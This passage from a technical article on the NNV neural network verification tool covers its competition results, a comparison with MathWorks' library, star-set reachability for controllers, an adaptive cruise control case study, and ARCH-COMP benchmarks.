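| Logic puzzles written as networks | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 194 | 31 | 194 |
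| Stability of neural network controllers | 80 | 9 | 80 |
| Image classifiers trained to be provably robust | 60 | 3 | 38 |

NNV was better at finding violations than at proving safety. In the main track, it found 963 violations to the winner's 1,182, but proved only 1,028 properties to the winner's 1,982. The clearest example is the logic puzzles, which use the conversion from 3-SAT to ReLU networks described earlier. NNV found a solution to all 50 puzzles that had one but could not prove any of the other 50 unsolvable, while four other tools gave correct answers for all 100.

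α,β-CROWN, built by a team from several US universities and RWTH Aachen, won in 2024, 2025 and 2026. It encloses each neuron between linear bounds, which a graphics processor can compute for many cases at once, and splits the problem further where the bounds are too loose. NNV's star methods run only on ordinary processors, which probably explains part of the gap, though the algorithms also differ. Bak and Doug Wehbe at Stony Brook University wrote the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

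NNV's entry has included the probabilistic mode since 2025. A correct verdict from this mode earns the same 10 points as a proof, so the count of 1,028 may include results that are not proofs in the usual sense.

Johnson, who leads the NNV team's entries, also helps to organise the competition. Developers of CORA, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck were also among the organisers in 2026. The organisers publish the results and the scoring scripts, so outsiders can check the rankings.

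### NNV3 and MathWorks' library

In the 2026 paper on NNV3, Tumlin and colleagues returned to ACAS Xu to compare NNV with the AI Verification Library from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB. They used 20 problems for each of properties 3 and 4, with a limit of 900 seconds per problem.

| Method | Property 3: safe / unsafe / unknown / timeout | Property 4: safe / unsafe / unknown / timeout |
| --- | --- | --- |
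| MathWorks' library | 0 / 3 / 17 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 19 / 0 |
| NNV3, exact star | 8 / 3 / 0 / 9 | 9 / 3 / 0 / 8 |
| NNV3, approximate star | 10 / 3 / 7 / 0 | 9 / 3 / 8 / 0 |

NNV did better than the library, but the library was a weak opponent because its only documented method for this kind of property computes a simple range for each output. The library's more precise method only checks whether a classification stays the same.

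In 2026, the exact method timed out after 900 seconds on 17 of 40 problems, even though it ran on a 24-core machine. In 2020 it had decided all 45 networks on both properties, and the slowest took 399 seconds on four cores of an older desktop. Tumlin and colleagues do not explain the difference, which could come from a change in the software or its settings, such as how many cores it used.

The competition entry did much better in the same year, solving 177 of the 186 ACAS Xu problems under a much shorter time limit, about two minutes per problem on average. But that entry combines several methods and the team adjusts it for each benchmark, so its results do not show how a single method performs with ordinary settings.

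On other networks the two tools were closer. Each decided 57 of the 62 problems in the maintenance benchmark. On a set of image classifiers called OVAL21, neither proved any of the 30 problems safe, and NNV found ten violations to the library's nine. Both proved a small network for handwritten digits robust on all 25 test images. NNV took 6 seconds there for the smallest changes to the image and 35 seconds for the largest, while the library took 10 seconds for each.

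### Use by other groups

Other groups have adopted star sets without using NNV. Besides nnenum, Brix and colleagues list NeVer2, a tool from the University of Genoa that uses star sets to represent verification problems and needs no paid licence. Antal and colleagues wrote their own star-set implementation in C++ and tested it on ACAS Xu, but they could not compare its speed with an existing MATLAB implementation because they had no MATLAB licence. NNV's developers say they wrote n2v in Python to make the tool easier for machine-learning researchers to adopt.

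## Control systems and the adaptive cruise control study

A proof about a single network covers one calculation, but a controller repeats its calculation many times a second, and each output affects the next input. A cruise control network reads the distance to the car in front and sets an acceleration, which changes the distance it reads a tenth of a second later. To prove such a system safe, NNV has to follow this loop from a set of starting states.

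Over-approximation is riskier here than in a single network because the extra points it adds at one step become part of the starting set for the next, where they can produce more. After 50 steps, a small error may have grown so large that the computed set can't be used to prove anything.

### One step of the loop

NNV stores the set of states that the plant could be in. In each control period it does the following:

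1. It computes the network's possible inputs from the state set. In the cruise control system, the distance is one car's position minus the other's, so this is a linear operation that turns one star into another.
2. It analyses the network on those inputs and gets a set of possible commands.
3. It moves the plant forward by one period, during which each command stays constant.
4. It uses the new state set as the start of the next period.

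The third step works well only if NNV keeps track of which command belongs to which state. For example, a plant might have one state variable x, which changes to x + u in each period, and its controller might compute u = −0.5x. If x starts between −1 and 1, the true range halves every period. A program that stored only the two separate ranges, −1 to 1 for x and −0.5 to 0.5 for u, would have to allow every combination. It would get −1.5 to 1.5 after one period and about −58 to 58 after ten, when the true range is −0.001 to 0.001.

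A star set avoids this because the state and the command share their predicate variables. If the state is α, the command is −0.5α, and their sum is 0.5α. Tran and colleagues say this is why star sets can avoid the rapid error growth of NNV's polyhedron method on linear plants.

### Linear plants

When the plant is linear and time advances in fixed steps, the new state is a matrix times the old state plus a matrix times the command. NNV can compute this update exactly using star sets. If it also analyzes the network exactly, it obtains the exact reachable set and, as with a single network, the complete set of counterexamples.

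The number of stars limits this method. The network can split each star into several pieces, each of which can split again at the next step. If every star split in two at each step, 50 steps would produce about 10¹⁵ stars. Real systems usually split less often, but Tran and colleagues still say the number grows quickly.

After each step, the faster method replaces all the current sets with a single one, their interval hull, which is the smallest box that contains them. This is sound, but it discards the relationships between state variables. Suppose two variables each range from 0 to 1 and are always equal. Their difference is always zero, but the box around them also contains the point (0, 1), so the difference now appears to range from −1 to 1.

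Tran, Cai and colleagues had already published exact and over-approximate star algorithms for control systems in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* (2019). They used these algorithms to search step by step for the critical starting condition at which a system stops being safe.

### Nonlinear plants

For plants with nonlinear equations of motion, NNV offers only over-approximate analysis. It analyses the network with star sets and passes the plant to CORA, which encloses its motion in zonotopes.

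All of these proofs also cover a limited time. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019), in *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*, note that reachability for nonlinear plants is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every case. They suggest that tools could extend a proof to unlimited time by finding sets that the system never leaves, but none of the tools they compared did so.

### The cruise control problem

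The second case study in the 2020 paper is an adaptive cruise control system. The car with the system, called the ego car, follows a lead car and uses radar to measure the distance and relative speed between them. It drives at a set speed of 30 metres per second (108 km/h) unless it must slow down to keep a safe distance. A ReLU network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the ego car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds.

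Each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration γ, which change according to

x′ = v, v′ = γ, γ′ = −2γ + 2a − μv².

A prime means the rate of change, a is the commanded acceleration, and μ = 0.0001 is a friction parameter. Without friction, the real acceleration in the third equation approaches the commanded one, closing about 86% of the difference in a second.

Tran and colleagues tested two versions of this plant. The nonlinear version uses the equations as written, in continuous time. The linear version sets μ to zero and advances in steps of 0.1 seconds.

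At the start, the lead car's driver suddenly brakes, with a = −5. For the next five seconds, the ego car has to satisfy

x_lead − x_ego ≥ 10 + 1.4 v_ego.

The lead car starts between 90 and 92 metres along the road. The ego car starts between 30 and 31 metres, travelling at 30 to 30.5 m/s. Neither car is accelerating at the start. The gap is therefore 59 to 62 metres and the rule requires 52 to 52.7, which leaves 6.3 to 10 metres to spare. The ego car cannot keep its speed, because the gap would then shrink by about 51 metres in five seconds even if the lead car started at 30 m/s.

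The ego car can break the rule without crashing, because the rule requires at least 10 metres between the cars whenever the ego car is not reversing.

### Results

The paper gives results for six ranges of the lead car's starting speed, all from the over-approximate method:

| Lead car's starting speed (m/s) | Linear plant | Time (s) | Nonlinear plant | Time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 to 30 | Safe | 9.60 | Unsafe | 346.62 |
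| 28 to 29 | Safe | 9.45 | Unsafe | 277.50 |
| 27 to 28 | Safe | 9.82 | Unsafe | 289.70 |
| 26 to 27 | Unsafe | 17.80 | Unsafe | 315.60 |
| 25 to 26 | Unsafe | 19.24 | Unsafe | 305.56 |
| 24 to 25 | Unsafe | 18.12 | Unsafe | 372.00 |

With the linear plant, the system is safe whenever the lead car starts at 27 m/s or more. Tran and colleagues call it unsafe below that speed, meaning only that at least one starting state in the range breaks the rule. Some starting states between 26 and 27 m/s may be safe.

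The controller could have avoided these violations. Suppose the ego car had braked exactly as hard as the lead car. In the worst case in the table, the lead car starts at 24 m/s, the ego car at 30.5, and the gap is 59 metres. The frictionless equations then give a spare distance after t seconds of

6.3 + 0.5t − 3.5(1 − e^(−2t)) metres,

which never falls below about 3.7.

The six linear problems took 84 seconds in total and the six nonlinear ones took 1,907, or 22.7 times as long. The unsafe linear problems took about twice as long as the safe ones, probably because NNV ran its 1,000 random simulations only when the computed set touched the unsafe region.

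### Whether friction explains the difference

Tran and colleagues call the nonlinear results surprising. They explain that they trained the controller on the linear model, and that adding a small friction term made it much less safe. They conclude that controllers trained in simulation may fail in real systems, because simulations never match them perfectly.

The general warning is reasonable, but a calculation from their equations suggests that friction is an unlikely cause. At 30 m/s, μv² is 0.09, which lowers a car's acceleration by at most 0.045 m/s². Over five seconds, with the same commands, this reduces its speed by about 0.2 m/s and its distance travelled by less than half a metre. The starting states vary by more than that, with a range of 0.5 m/s in the ego car's speed and 3 metres in the gap. NNV proved the linear system safe for all of those starting states when the lead car started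 at 27 m/s or more.

Friction also slows both cars, but it slows the ego car more while that car is the faster one, which slightly widens the gap. A higher starting speed for the lead car has a much larger effect. Starting at 29 m/s instead of 27 puts it 10 metres further ahead after five seconds, but the nonlinear system was still unsafe with lead-car starting speeds of 29 to 30 m/s.

The two versions also treat time differently, but this is unlikely to explain the results either. The method for discretizing the linear plant gives exact values at each 0.1-second step when commands stay constant between steps. It could miss a violation between steps, but if all accelerations and commands stay within 5 m/s², the spare distance can dip by only about 5 centimetres in that interval.

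Nor should the looseness of the nonlinear analysis matter, because NNV reports "unsafe" only after a simulation has found a real violation.

The remaining possibilities include a controller that reacts very strongly to small changes in some states and a difference in the set-up that the paper does not describe. Running the continuous model with μ = 0 would show whether friction matters, but Tran and colleagues do not report doing so.

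The yearly ARCH-COMP comparison, described below, includes a cruise control problem with the same friction term and a controller of the same size. NNV proved that system safe, so friction does not always make such a controller unsafe. But the lead car in this problem brakes at only −2 and starts at about 32 m/s, with a gap of 79 to 100 metres. An ego car that held its speed would satisfy the rule with about 15 metres to spare, so the result is weak evidence of how the controller behaves in an emergency.

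### NNV at ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of tools that verify physical systems, and since 2019 it has had a category for neural network controllers. The participants agree on the problems and do not rank the tools. Members of the NNV team help write the category's reports.

Three tools took part in the first year, with five problems. NNV computed reachable sets for two of them, cruise control and TORA, a cart on a spring that a rotating weight has to steady. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give a different reason for each failure:

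- In the cart-pole problem, which involves balancing a pole on a moving cart, the controller always pushes with full force to the left or right. NNV could not handle this switching.
- In a problem with three state variables, CORA ran out of memory. The over-approximation error grew so much that CORA kept splitting the set into smaller pieces, apparently without end.
- A simple model of a car needed two control inputs, and NNV allowed only one. The developers removed this limit after the competition.

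Sherlock, a tool that replaces the network with a polynomial and a bound on the error, verified the four problems other than cart-pole. It took less than 4 seconds to verify cruise control for part of the starting range, and 329 seconds to verify the car model. The third tool, Verisig, rewrites a sigmoid or tanh network as differential equations to analyse the network and the plant together. It did not support ReLU, so its developers had to retrain the controllers. Verisig analysed only half a second of the cart-pole problem.

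For NNV 2.0, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues added support for plants that switch between different sets of equations. Manzanas Lopez (2024) reports speedups of up to ten times among returning tools and cites NNV's results on two of the TORA controllers as an example.

The competition also became stronger in 2022, when CORA and POLAR entered (Manzanas Lopez, 2022). CORA, a component of NNV, now also competed against it. POLAR, like Verisig 2.0 and the later POLAR-Express, uses Taylor models, which describe a state as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small error range. This preserves more of the connection between variables than a box does.

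By 2025 there were 12 problems and five tools, all running on the same server. NNV solved at least part of six problems. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, say that its over-approximation was too loose for the other six. The table gives times in seconds for some of the problems:

| Problem in 2025 | NNV | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
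| Cruise control | 26.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 25.0 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 232.1 |
| TORA, sigmoid controller | 118.3 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| Single pendulum | 99.5 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 11.1 |
| Airplane (unsafe) | 36.0 | 2.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 405.3 | 2.0 | 20.9 | 5.2 |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | Not solved | 423.5 | 129.4 | Not solved |
| Simple car model | Not solved | 8.1 | 10.1 | 16.3 |
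| Rotating rigid body | Not solved | 3.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Quadrotor | Not solved | 30.4 | 3,484.9 | Not solved |

CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN, the winner of the main network verification competition, to control systems. JuliaReach analyses the network with zonotopes and the plant with Taylor models. The fifth tool, immrax, took 0.07 seconds on cruise control, but it models the controller as updating continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds. This changes the problem, and in two other cases it changed the verdict.

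NNV was the slowest of the four tools in the table on every problem it solved except TORA with the ReLU controller. This was partly because it had to divide the starting states into many small regions to limit its errors. It used 1,400 regions for the single pendulum, compared with JuliaReach's 12. For TORA with the sigmoid controller, it used 384, while JuliaReach did not need to divide the starting states at all.

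NNV uses CORA for nonlinear plants, so CORA's lead over NNV probably comes mostly from how the two tools analyse the network and pass sets between the network and the plant. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved sides, for both tasks.

How a controller was trained also affected how hard it was to verify. One robot had to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. CORA verified its robust controller, which was trained on sets of states instead of individual ones, about 200 times faster than its standard controller. NNV could verify only the robust controller.

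NNV did better on VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that tells a pilot to climb or descend. Checking an ACAS Xu network tests a single piece of advice, but this problem follows an encounter for ten seconds, with new advice every second. NNV settled all eight cases, proving three safe and five unsafe, in about 3 to 5 seconds each. The cases cover only pilots who always choose the middle acceleration that the advice allows or always choose the worst. At one starting descent rate, the aircraft stayed far enough apart with the middle choice but not with the worst one.

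NNV did not take part in 2026. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares the other four tools on the same 12 problems. They solved almost the same cases as in 2025. JuliaReach became much faster, cutting its time on TORA with the ReLU controller from 232 seconds to 66.

The controllers in these problems are still small, with at most five hidden layers and fewer than a thousand neurons. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that frequent control steps are one reason some problems remain difficult. The current cart-pole problem, for example, has a control period of 0.02 seconds and lasts ten seconds, so a tool must analyze 500 control steps. Only CORA verified it, after reducing each starting range to 40% of its original width.
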